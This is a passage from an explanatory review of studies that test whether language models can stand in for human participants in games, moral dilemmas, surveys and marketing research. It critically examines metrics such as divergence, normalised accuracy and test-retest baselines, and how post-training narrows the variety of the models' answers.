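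They also gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 access to Arad and Rubinstein's paper, using software that finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The paper includes the students' results, so the models could have copied the distribution. The divergence fell to 0.19 for GPT-4 and 0.29 for GPT-3.5, but both models' answers still differed significantly from the students'.

Fine-tuning brought the models' answers closest to the students' choices. Gao and colleagues built a training set of 108 answers with the same distribution as those choices, and added reasons based on the paper's descriptions. After training, the divergence from the students' choices was 0.02 for GPT-4o and 0.04 for GPT-3.5. Only GPT-4o's answers became statistically indistinguishable from the students' (p = 0.34, against 0.012 for GPT-3.5).

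GPT-4o's success is limited. The test compared the model with the same data it had trained on, and a high p-value means only that the test found no difference. GPT-4o's answers still varied less than the students', with a spread ratio of about 0.7. Lee (2026), a co-author of the study, adds in the presentation *Can AI Stand in for Your Consumers?* that the fine-tuned model fails on a simple variation of the game. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on many psychology experiments, didn't match the students on the original game.

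### Memory of famous experiments

Earlier studies had found that language models reason at least as deeply as people in a better-known game, the beauty contest. In this game, each player chooses a number, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Gao and colleagues suspected that the models' training data contained so much about this game that the models could repeat what people do in it. They asked each model 100 times for the instructions to both games. The models gave correct instructions for the beauty contest 75–100% of the time. For the 11–20 game, only Claude 3 Sonnet gave any correct instructions, in 2.9% of its attempts.

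This is a serious problem for research that validates proxies on classic experiments. If a model has memorised the published result, a good match doesn't show how it will do in a new experiment, which is what researchers need a proxy for. But the recitation test is only indirect evidence of memorisation. A model may have learned the results of a game without being able to state its rules, and Lee cites research showing that simple prompts miss much of what models have memorised. The games also differ in other ways. Arad and Rubinstein point out that players can find the beauty contest's equilibrium without thinking about levels, so a model may do well in it for reasons other than memory.

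### What one game can show

Two variants of the 11–20 game show how much a judgement of a model can depend on the choice of game. In one, a player who asks for 20 wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11. In the other, every number below 20 guarantees the same 17 shekels, so thinking further ahead doesn't reduce the guaranteed payment. Arad and Rubinstein's students most often chose 19 in both variants, at 47% in the first and 40% in the second.

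GPT-4 answered 19 in all three versions, but its divergence from people was 0.72 in the original game and 0.34 and 0.40 in the variants, because people's answers changed. Gao and colleagues rightly object that GPT-4 doesn't react to changes that people react to. But someone who had tested only the first variant would have thought GPT-4 about twice as close to people as someone who had tested only the original game.

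The paper also misreports people's choices in the second variant. Arad and Rubinstein report that the balance between 17, 18 and 19 shifted significantly towards 19, but Gao and colleagues write that people's choices didn't change significantly, and they count GPT-3.5's large shift as unlike people. GPT-3.5 moved in the same direction as people, but much too far, since it now asked for 19 every time.

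Only 108 students took part, so the 32% share who chose 17 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and 17 may not really be more popular than 18. That margin is far too small to explain why GPT-4 chose 19 in every session when only 12% of students did. The study is therefore strong evidence against the claim that models generally reproduce human behaviour in experiments, but only weak evidence about how often they fail, because it covers one game and compares models with economics students from one university.

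The result also depends on when the models were tested. When Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment in October 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet had switched from nearly always asking for 20 to nearly always asking for 19. Lee's February 2026 presentation still relies on 2024 models, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer ones. Newer models reason much better, but that doesn't necessarily make them better proxies for people, since a perfect reasoner could also give the same answer in every session.

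In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, so a strategic player offers more than in the dictator game. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten leading models, and only five offered more in the ultimatum game. Four models were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and for the other four it depended on the amount at stake. Asking for "human-like" decisions generally raised offers in the ultimatum game, which would make a model that offers too little a better proxy for people but an overly generous model a worse one.

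The story around a game can affect players' choices as much as its rules do. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, cite research in which people chose differently when the same game was about Wall Street rather than a community. In their own experiments, GPT-4 and Llama 2 responded to both the payoffs and the story. This is encouraging, because a good stand-in for people should respond to both, but it doesn't show that the models weigh the two as people do.

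### Moral dilemmas and the word "no"

A model might answer "no" when asked whether a nurse should report a colleague's mistake, and "no" again when asked whether she should stay silent. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found this kind of inconsistency in several models but not in people.

In Cheung and colleagues' first study, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 responded to 22 dilemmas, either by giving advice or by answering as a research participant. A representative sample of 285 Americans answered the same dilemmas. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. Where breaking a moral rule would bring a greater benefit, the models usually preferred doing nothing to acting. People also have this preference, called omission bias, but it was stronger in the models. In a second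 study, with 490 people, the researchers confirmed this and found that every model except GPT-4o also leaned towards answering "no". According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, models also showed both biases in dilemmas drawn from more everyday situations, where people showed neither. The technology news site 404 Media reports that, according to the paper, post-training may have introduced the preference for "no".

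The two biases need different checks. Researchers can detect the preference for "no" by asking each question in two versions, one where "yes" means acting and one where "yes" means not acting. This doesn't detect omission bias, because a model that always favours inaction will give consistent answers, "no" to the first version and "yes" to the second. Researchers can only tell that it favours inaction too often by comparing its answers with people's.

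Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, looked for the yes-no bias in ten newer models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Each dilemma had one course of action that broke a moral rule for the greater good. Huang asked whether the model approved of a course and, separately, whether it opposed it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the rule-breaking course when this requires a "yes", and p₋ the probability that it supports it when this requires a "no". Then

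bias = p₊ − p₋

For example, a model might support the course 30% of the time in the first version and 80% in the second. Its bias would be −0.5, a strong tendency to answer "no". Averaging the two versions would cancel this bias and give 55% support.

A model may favour "no" because it prefers the word itself, or because it prefers the last option and the prompt lists "yes" before "no". Huang separated these effects by testing both orders. With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position. When "no" came first, the position effect worked in the other direction and the bias was −0.49.

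GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, seemed almost unbiased on this test, at −0.08. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which answer. The model then showed a bias of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. In an ordinary yes-or-no question, affirming something always means saying "yes", so a preference for affirming and an aversion to the word "yes" can cancel each other out. Asking a question both ways is therefore a useful check, but a biased model can still pass it.

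Reasoning reduced some of these effects but did not reliably remove them. Sonnet 4.5's bias shrank by 0.70, and Luna's tendency to affirm fell to 0.22 at the highest reasoning setting tested. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum setting. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones.

The most effective remedy was to let the models answer in their own words and have a second model classify the answers. The models took a clear position in 97.5% of cases, and classifiers from two companies agreed 99.3% of the time. These positions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' ratings on numerical scales. The results support earlier work on multiple-choice questions, which also argued for written answers. But Huang tested whether models are consistent with themselves and did not test whether they agree with people, so a model could pass all of these tests and still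 have the omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found.

### The source of a statement and the opinion of the person asking

Survey questions often mention who holds a view, for example by saying that a minister supports a policy. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) measured how much naming a source changes a model's agreement with a statement. Four models, OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral, wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 political, social and health topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement ten times, once with no source and nine times with a named one, such as "a person", "a person from China" or another model. This produced 192,000 ratings.

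When the statements had no stated source, average agreement was generally above 90%. Attributing the same statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6 percentage points overall and 24 points on international politics. On international politics, agreement fell by 14 points for Grok 2, 3 points for o3-mini and 5 points for Mistral, though Mistral's drop was not statistically significant.

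DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". In its reasoning, it wrote that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The question was whether it agreed with the statement, but it seems to have judged whether the statement suited the speaker. The direction of the effect depended on the topic, and DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to Chinese people.

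Germani and Spitale found that a source label can change a model's answer a great deal. People also judge a message by its source, and without human ratings of these statements, we can't tell whether the label affects models more than people. When agreement starts at 95%, a label can lower it much further than it can raise it.

The effect of the asker's own opinion is harder to study because that opinion may contain real information. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, use simulated medical consultations in which a patient names a preferred diagnosis or describes the symptoms in a way that favours it. Each case has a correct diagnosis, so researchers can tell whether following the patient made the answer worse. Opinion polls have no correct answers, so researchers have to compare the model's answers with people's answers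 to the same leading question.

The effect may also differ between generations of models. Huang cites a 2026 study by Parikh that tested 45 models with tag questions (ones that end in a phrase like "isn't it?") and reports that sycophancy reversed between generations. A correction based on an older model could therefore push a newer model's answers further from people's.

### Small rewordings that change the meaning

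In most of these experiments, the model's answers changed when they should not have. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models fail to change their answers when the meaning of a scenario changes. Dillion and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's across 464 short scenarios. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, to change the meaning a lot. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rate both.

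On the original scenarios, every model's ratings had a correlation of at least 0.97 with people's. On the reworded ones, the correlation was 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.64 for Llama 3.1 70B. People's average rating of a scenario moved by 2.20 points after the rewording. GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, Llama's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. These are some of the changes:

| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
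|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Shielding a partner → money from falling debris | 3.1 → 0.0 | 4.0 → 3.9 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
| Breaking → taking a wounded fighter's hand to get information | −2.3 → −1.2 | −3.9 → −2.6 |

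Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar text rather than similar meaning. The first three rows fit this well. But in the last row, GPT-4o-mini's ratings moved slightly more than people's did, so the new wording must have had some effect. Part of the problem may be that its ratings were nearly always close to −4 or +4, so a milder judgement was unlikely to change the number.

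The researchers chose rewordings that they expected to cause trouble, and some of the results are very odd, such as a sentence about an elderly mosquito at a lift. The 2.20 and 0.42 points therefore don't estimate how models do on typical survey questions. The instructions told both people and models that strange wording was not an error, which makes it less likely that the models were correcting what looked like typing mistakes. A stronger model of 2026 would probably notice the difference between "wrongfully" and "rightfully". But testing whether its ratings would then move as far as people's would require new human ratings, because the published ones may be in its training data.

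These results suggest that robustness tests can mislead when they give higher scores for unchanged answers. GPT-4o-mini would have ranked first of the four models on such a test, although its ratings followed the changes in people's judgements least.

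## Personas, life histories and examples in the prompt

Demographic profiles did not make models play the 11–20 game more like people, but they are still the usual way to simulate a particular kind of respondent. Researchers have also tried putting much more information into the prompt, up to the transcript of a two-hour interview with the person the model should imitate.

### Demographic personas

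Argyle and colleagues, who introduced the term "silicon samples" in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3 descriptions of real participants in a 2016 American election survey. They reported that its answers were distributed much like people's within demographic groups. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, rescored the same predictions for about 4,300 people and four political attitudes. The typical spread ratio was 0.99, so the simulated sample was about as varied as the real one. But after they subtracted each question's average, GPT-3's predictions explained only 11% of the differences between people, so it often gave opinions to the wrong people.

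Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, an unfinished working paper, tested demographic personas on 30 policy questions from a 2021 survey of over 17,000 Americans. Claude 3 Haiku, the most accurate model for individuals, got 72% of the answers right. Since guessing the majority view is often correct too, they also calculated the proportionate reduction in error:

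PRE = (E₁ − E₂) / E₁

E₁ is the number of errors from always predicting the majority view, and E₂ is the number the model makes. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.35, so it made about a third fewer errors than always predicting the majority view would.

Gemini 3 Flash's estimates of public support for a policy were typically off by 7 percentage points, but its estimates within each party were typically off by 20 points for Democrats and 33 for Republicans. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out when the parties are combined. Suppose two parties are the same size, and 70% of one and 30% of the other support a policy. If a model gives every simulated person their party's majority view, it estimates support at 100% and 0%. Its estimate of overall support is still correct at 50%, but the gap between the parties has grown from 40 points to 100.

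Shor and colleagues found that models rely heavily on the party named in the profile. On a combined left–right score, simulated Democrats and Republicans were further apart than real ones in 26 of 27 models. Silver Bulletin read the research as showing the opposite. Shor and colleagues also conclude that models do worse on rare groups such as Black Republicans, but in their figures for GPT-3.5, the typical error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans (27 points) than for white Republicans (29). Among Democrats, it was larger for Black respondents (16 points) than for white respondents (9).

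Even the order of the facts in a profile can affect a model's answers. Shor and colleagues shuffled the order 100 times for 200 respondents and gave the profiles to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Support varied by 6 to 20 percentage points across the shuffles, depending on the question. On abortion in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, it ranged from 21% to 41%. They don't report how much support varied when the order stayed the same, so part of the range may be due to chance.

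Shor and colleagues also cite Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, who argue that models "flatten" identity groups, missing the variety of views within a group and reducing its members to stereotypes. In the example of the two parties, flattening each party also exaggerates the difference between them.

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that more detailed personas gave less accurate predictions on marketing tasks. Personas with only an age and a gender predicted consumers' behaviour with 61.8% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for automatically written customer profiles and 50.7% for profiles defined by experts. As the researchers added attributes, the models' internal representations of different personas also became more alike. In one Qwen model, the average distance between them fell by about 60%. The researchers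 blame interference between attributes, but accuracy may have fallen simply because invented hobbies and career goals contain no information about the real customers and give the model more chances to draw a wrong conclusion.

### Two-hour interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used real life histories instead. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, covering their life story and their views on society. The researchers put each full transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into GPT-4o's prompt and told the model to imitate that person while answering 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants also answered these questions themselves, twice, two weeks apart.

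Park and colleagues reported that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants' own second answers. This does not mean that 85% of the simulated answers were right. The model chose the same option as the person 68.85% of the time, and people repeated their own earlier answer 81.25% of the time. The 85% is the first figure divided by the second:

normalised accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

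This number should be judged against what a model would score without knowing anything about the person. Random guessing would be right 27% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.33. A revision from late 2026 gives a more demanding comparison, always guessing the most common answer to each question. In this version, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the first.

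| Source of the prediction | Matches the person's answer | Divided by people's own consistency | Progress from the most common answer to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Model with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
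| The person, two weeks apart | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

A forecaster who knows nothing about individuals therefore scores 0.75. Giving the model demographics barely improves on that, but giving it the interview closes half of the remaining gap. This is the best evidence so far that a model can use information about a person.

A model can score 1.00 or higher on normalised accuracy without being a perfect copy of a person. Suppose someone gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, more or less at random. Two of this person's answers match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 1.18 (0.80 / 0.68). People's own consistency is a useful reference point, but a good forecaster can exceed it.

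Some of the gain comes from finding facts in the transcript. The interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave the model a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. If a participant mentions studying full time, for example, the model can infer that they probably have no boss. An interview much shorter than two hours may be enough, because accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers randomly removed 80% of the interview.

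Richer information also reduced stereotyping and flattening without removing them:

| | Demographics only | Interview and survey answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread ratio | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two attitudes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

When prompts gave only a person's demographics, the person's ideology predicted their simulated opinions about twice as well as it predicts real ones. The simulations also exaggerated the results of five social science experiments. The median simulated effect was 8.2 times as large as the effect in people when the prompts gave only demographics, and 4.9 times as large when they gave the fullest information.

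In economic games played for real money, the extra information did not improve predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.28 with interviews and 0.29 with all the information, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. What people say about themselves in an interview may not show how they will divide money.

Park and two colleagues have since founded Simile, which sells digital twins, and another co-author holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but made the revisions afterwards.

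### Everyone's average as a prediction

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each answer more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. They invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or accept a hiring algorithm. GPT-4.1 answered as each person's digital twin. Accuracy here is how close the twin's answer is to the person's on the response scale.

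| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (GPT-4.1) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The hundreds of extra answers raised the correlation but hardly changed accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might both give a rating of 3, while twins built from the full data might give 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point per person, so they are equally accurate, but only the second pair ranks the two people correctly. A correct ranking would help a company find its most interested customers.

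The twins' averages were not very close to people's either, differing by 0.35 standard deviations on average. Peng and colleagues compare this to the error from surveying roughly ten people. Using GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not solve the problem. The twins also strongly favored the default option in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, which suggests the model had learned the published result.

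Ahn and colleagues explain how a model can score well without knowing much about individuals. They split person p's answer to question i into four parts:

answer = m_i + a_p + b_pi + e_pi

Here m_i is everyone's average answer to the question, and a_p is the person's general tendency to answer high or low. The term b_pi is the person's lasting view on this question, such as an unusual fondness for jazz, and e_pi is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. The researchers could estimate each part because the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. The general tendency made up 6% of the variation around the question averages, the question-specific views 55% and noise 39%.

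The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific views. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of those views, so most of what the twins missed was not random.

On many questions, people's answers lie fairly close to the average. A model that predicts the average for everyone therefore makes small errors and looks accurate. Ahn and colleagues compared the models with exactly this prediction, using the average of the other participants' answers:

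| Data and model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of everyone's average | Share of differences between people explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |

In Twin-2K-500, people reproduced their own answers with an accuracy of 81.6%. The digital twins reached 89% of that accuracy, while predicting the average answer for everyone reached 93%. Of the 52 published studies that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, only six compared predictions with each person's answers to several questions, and none of the six used the average as a baseline.

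A high correlation can mislead in the same way if researchers calculate it across questions. Nearly everyone agrees more with "I care about my family" than with "I enjoy being ill", so if a model gives everyone the average answer to each question, its answers will correlate well with each person's. Peng and colleagues instead calculated the correlation across people for each question, so predicting the average doesn't raise it. They note that this is one reason their figures are lower than Park and colleagues'.

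The comparison with everyone's average somewhat understates how useful models are in practice. Nobody can calculate the average answer to a new question without asking people, but a model can estimate it. In the 19 studies, the model's average answer to each question correlated with people's average at 0.77. But a seller who claims that its twins can predict what individual customers will say should be able to show that they do so more accurately than the average does.

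The two groups' results are easier to reconcile if personal data help mainly when they bear on the question. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about support for policies, the question-specific views that the model recovered accounted for 13.4% of the variation around the averages. On 29 other questions, they accounted for only 0.4%, although people's own views were nearly as stable on those questions. Park and colleagues tested standard social attitudes after long conversations about life and society, and their fullest prompts included answers to other questions from the same survey. By contrast, many of Peng and colleagues' questions were about unfamiliar situations.

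A large amount of loosely related text may therefore add little. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4 and three open models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. Adding the posts did not consistently improve the models' answers, and longer selections did not reliably help. The models did best on people with average scores, who are the easiest to predict without knowing anything about them.

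### Sixty ways to build a twin

Kinzinger and Hartmann tested which parts of a twin's prompt matter, using 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. They held back 183 questions and built twins from the rest. The twins received one of five amounts of information, from 38 demographic facts alone to those facts plus 728 other answers. The information took one of two forms, and the model either reasoned before answering or didn't. Testing these conditions on three open models (Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3) gave 60 combinations and over 2.1 million answers.

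| Change | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| From demographics to all available answers | +5.2 points | +0.22 |
| From a written summary to past answers as chat turns | +0.8 (Qwen), +6.2 (Gemma), +7.2 (Ministral) | Little change |
| From no reasoning to reasoning | Within about 2 points | +0.07 (Qwen), +0.04 (Gemma), −0.02 (Ministral) |

More information helped most on questions that a model without personal data usually got wrong. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points on those questions and by 2.2 on the easiest ones. The first quarter of the extra answers did not raise accuracy on average, and the last quarter added little to the correlation. Choosing the questions on which people differed most worked no better than choosing at random.

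In the chat format, each old survey question appears as a message from the user and the person's answer as the model's reply, so the prompt contains hundreds of examples of how this person answers. Models in the 11–20 game mostly copied the numbers in their examples, which did not make them more human. Copying is more useful here because the examples come from the person the model should imitate. The format also keeps details that a summary loses. For example, one woman chose the lowest point on a six-point scale for how annoyed she gets when others take up her attention, but her summary included only that she "does not react annoyed". The chat format makes the prompt almost three times as long, and reasoning took 3 to 21 times as long to run.

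The best accuracy was 78.8%, with Gemma, and the best correlation was 0.59, with Qwen. Both used the chat format, reasoning and all the available information. That correlation is about three times as high as Peng and colleagues' 0.20, and Kinzinger and Hartmann think the most likely reason is that the German answers contain more information about each person. The choice of held-out questions probably matters just as much. They were a random selection from the same survey as the twins' data. More than half were about migration, housing or work, and under 4% were about attitudes, values or personality. Someone's other answers about their home and job reveal a good deal about the missing ones. A firm could reasonably use such twins to fill gaps in its customer records, but these results are weak evidence that the twins can predict reactions to a new product.

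### Turning a written reaction into a rating

Language models simulating customers often give the same few ratings. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, argue that this happens because the models are asked for a number. Their method, semantic similarity rating, has the model write a reaction and then converts the text into a rating.

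The model first receives a demographic profile and a picture of a product concept, and writes a short statement about whether it would buy the product. A second model turns the statement into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers have already written five reference statements, one for each point from "definitely not" to "definitely yes", and made embeddings of those too. They then measure how similar the reaction is to each reference statement, using the angle between the two embeddings. With s_r as the similarity to the statement for rating r, the probability of that rating is

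p_r = s_r / (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)

For example, if the five similarities were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6, the simulated customer would count as 5% of a "1", 10% of a "2", 15% of a "3", 40% of a "4" and 30% of a "5". Maier and colleagues averaged the result over six sets of reference statements.

Semantic similarity rating was tested on 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated how likely they were to buy personal care products. The match between people's and the model's answers was scored as 1 minus the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, so a score of 1 is a perfect match. When GPT-4o had to give a number, it usually answered 3, while most people answered 4 or 5, and the score was 0.26. Semantic similarity rating raised the score to 0.88.

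This is a large improvement, but part of the variety comes from converting written reactions into ratings. In the example above, a single reaction counts towards all five ratings, so the sample would appear to have a range of opinions even if every simulated customer wrote the same sentence. A realistic distribution therefore doesn't show that the simulated customers differ from one another as people do.

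The paper's best-known claim is that the method reaches 90% of human test–retest reliability. Maier and colleagues did not ask anyone the same question twice. They randomly split each survey's respondents into two halves, calculated the average rating of each product in both, and measured how well the halves agreed across the 57 products. They repeated this 2,000 times. The score is

attainment = average correlation between model and people / average correlation between the two halves

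The 90% therefore describes how well the model ranks products by their average rating, not the share of customers whose answers it predicts. The products' average ratings were also very close, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of only 0.1. Each half contained about 80 people, so if individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, chance alone would shift a product's average by about 0.1. The two halves may therefore not have agreed very well.

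If the two halves had a correlation of 0.6, a score of 90% would mean a correlation of 0.54 between the model and people, which would explain about 29% of the variance in the products' averages. Scores could also exceed 100%. A model that predicted every product's true average exactly would have a correlation of √0.6, or about 0.77, with either half, and would score 129%.

Asking GPT-4o directly for a number already scored about 80% on ranking, so the method's 90% is also a smaller gain than it appears. Correlation ignores the size of differences, so exaggerating them doesn't lower the model's score. The simulated averages were much further apart than the real ones, so a manager might reject a product that customers like only slightly less than the others.

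Without the demographic profiles, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the distribution of people's ratings even better, at 0.91, but its ranking score fell from 92% to 50%. It rated nearly every product highly, as the real customers did, and its ratings hardly differed between products. A researcher who checked only the distribution would have chosen the version that was worse at ranking products.

Seven of the nine authors work at PyMC Labs, a consulting firm, and two at Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products, so both employers have an interest in the method working. The evidence covers one type of product in one country, and another way of converting written reactions into ratings may work better for other questions. When Maier and colleagues asked how relevant a concept was, they also had Gemini assign the ratings. This ranked the products better than semantic similarity rating did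 (91% against 82%) but matched the distribution of answers less well (0.62 against 0.81).

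## How developers' training changes a model's answers

Developers had already trained nearly all of the models in the persona and interview experiments as assistants before researchers asked them to imitate people. Researchers compare the same model at different stages of training to see how this post-training changes its answers.

### The first comparison

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and the developers had trained the other five further on example replies or human feedback. The researchers read each model's probabilities for the answer options and calculated

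similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance from people's answers and N is the number of options. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-003, its newest post-trained model in the study.

| Similarity to the answers of | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative people | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 |
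| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| People earning under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| People earning $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Santurkar and colleagues concluded that human feedback had shifted OpenAI's models towards liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. But text-davinci-003, which was tuned with human feedback, was less similar to every group in the table, including liberals, than the base model davinci was. Similarity fell less for liberals and high earners than for the other groups.

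The main reason was that text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 99%, as it did for approving of Joe Biden. Santurkar and colleagues therefore sharpened each political group's answers until the most common one dominated, and found that the model's answers were close to the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. Someone who compared only the most common answer to each question would have thought the model represented Democrats well.

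This comparison could not fully isolate the effect of the developers' training, because the companies had published too little about how they trained each model. Part of davinci's higher score may also come from a lack of information, since base models tend to split their answers evenly, and an even split is seldom very far from the views of a divided public.

### How training favours one reply

The first stage of post-training makes the developers' example replies more probable. If the examples all come from a few writers, or from another model, other replies that might have been just as good become less likely.

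Preference training can narrow the replies much further. It rewards the replies that raters prefer and penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. The best solution to that trade-off is

p_new(reply) ∝ p_old(reply) × exp(r / β)

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the usual method, the difference in reward between two replies is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Suppose the model starts by giving two replies equally often, and raters prefer the first in 60% of comparisons, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. With β at 0.1, the new odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model now gives the first reply 98% of the time.

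This suits an assistant, since a user who asks how to treat a burn wants the better reply every time, but it is bad for a silicon sample, because a 60% majority becomes almost unanimous.

The training stage that most reduces the variety of a model's answers differs between models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two assistants built from the same base model on 15 tasks. In the first stage, one lost 62% of the base model's variety and the other lost 38%. The second assistant's variety fell most sharply in preference training. Two other models had written the first assistant's training examples, which may explain why its replies became so alike. The tasks included maths and code, so these percentages may not apply to opinions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models' outputs varied more than the texts they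 should have matched, so narrowing isn't inevitable.

### One model from start to finish

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, used the World Values Survey to follow a single model through its training. Ziaei described real respondents from 12 countries in about 60 words each, covering age, gender, country, religion, trust in others, community life and two scales of cultural values. The models then answered six questions as these people, giving 10,000 answers in total. The questions included how important family is, how much confidence people have in their government, and whether homosexuality is justifiable.

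The research institute Ai2 turned the base model, Llama 3.1 70B, into an assistant called Tulu 3. Ai2 released a version after each of the three training stages, which used example replies, preference judgements, and rewards for solving tasks with checkable answers. Ziaei then trained the second-stage version on survey respondents' answers to 15 other questions. The Western countries in the table are Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. The others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

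| Version | Exact matches | Spread ratio | Spread ratio, Western countries | Spread ratio, other countries | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| After example replies | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| After preference judgements | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| After checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
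| Second-stage version plus survey training | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

The first stage halved the spread of answers and raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. It also opened a gap between Western and other countries that the base model didn't have. The later stages changed little. Survey training then raised accuracy by 8.2 points. It narrowed the spread further, but still brought the simulated answers closer to people's answers overall, because it moved them towards where most people's answers were. The base model's answers were closer still.

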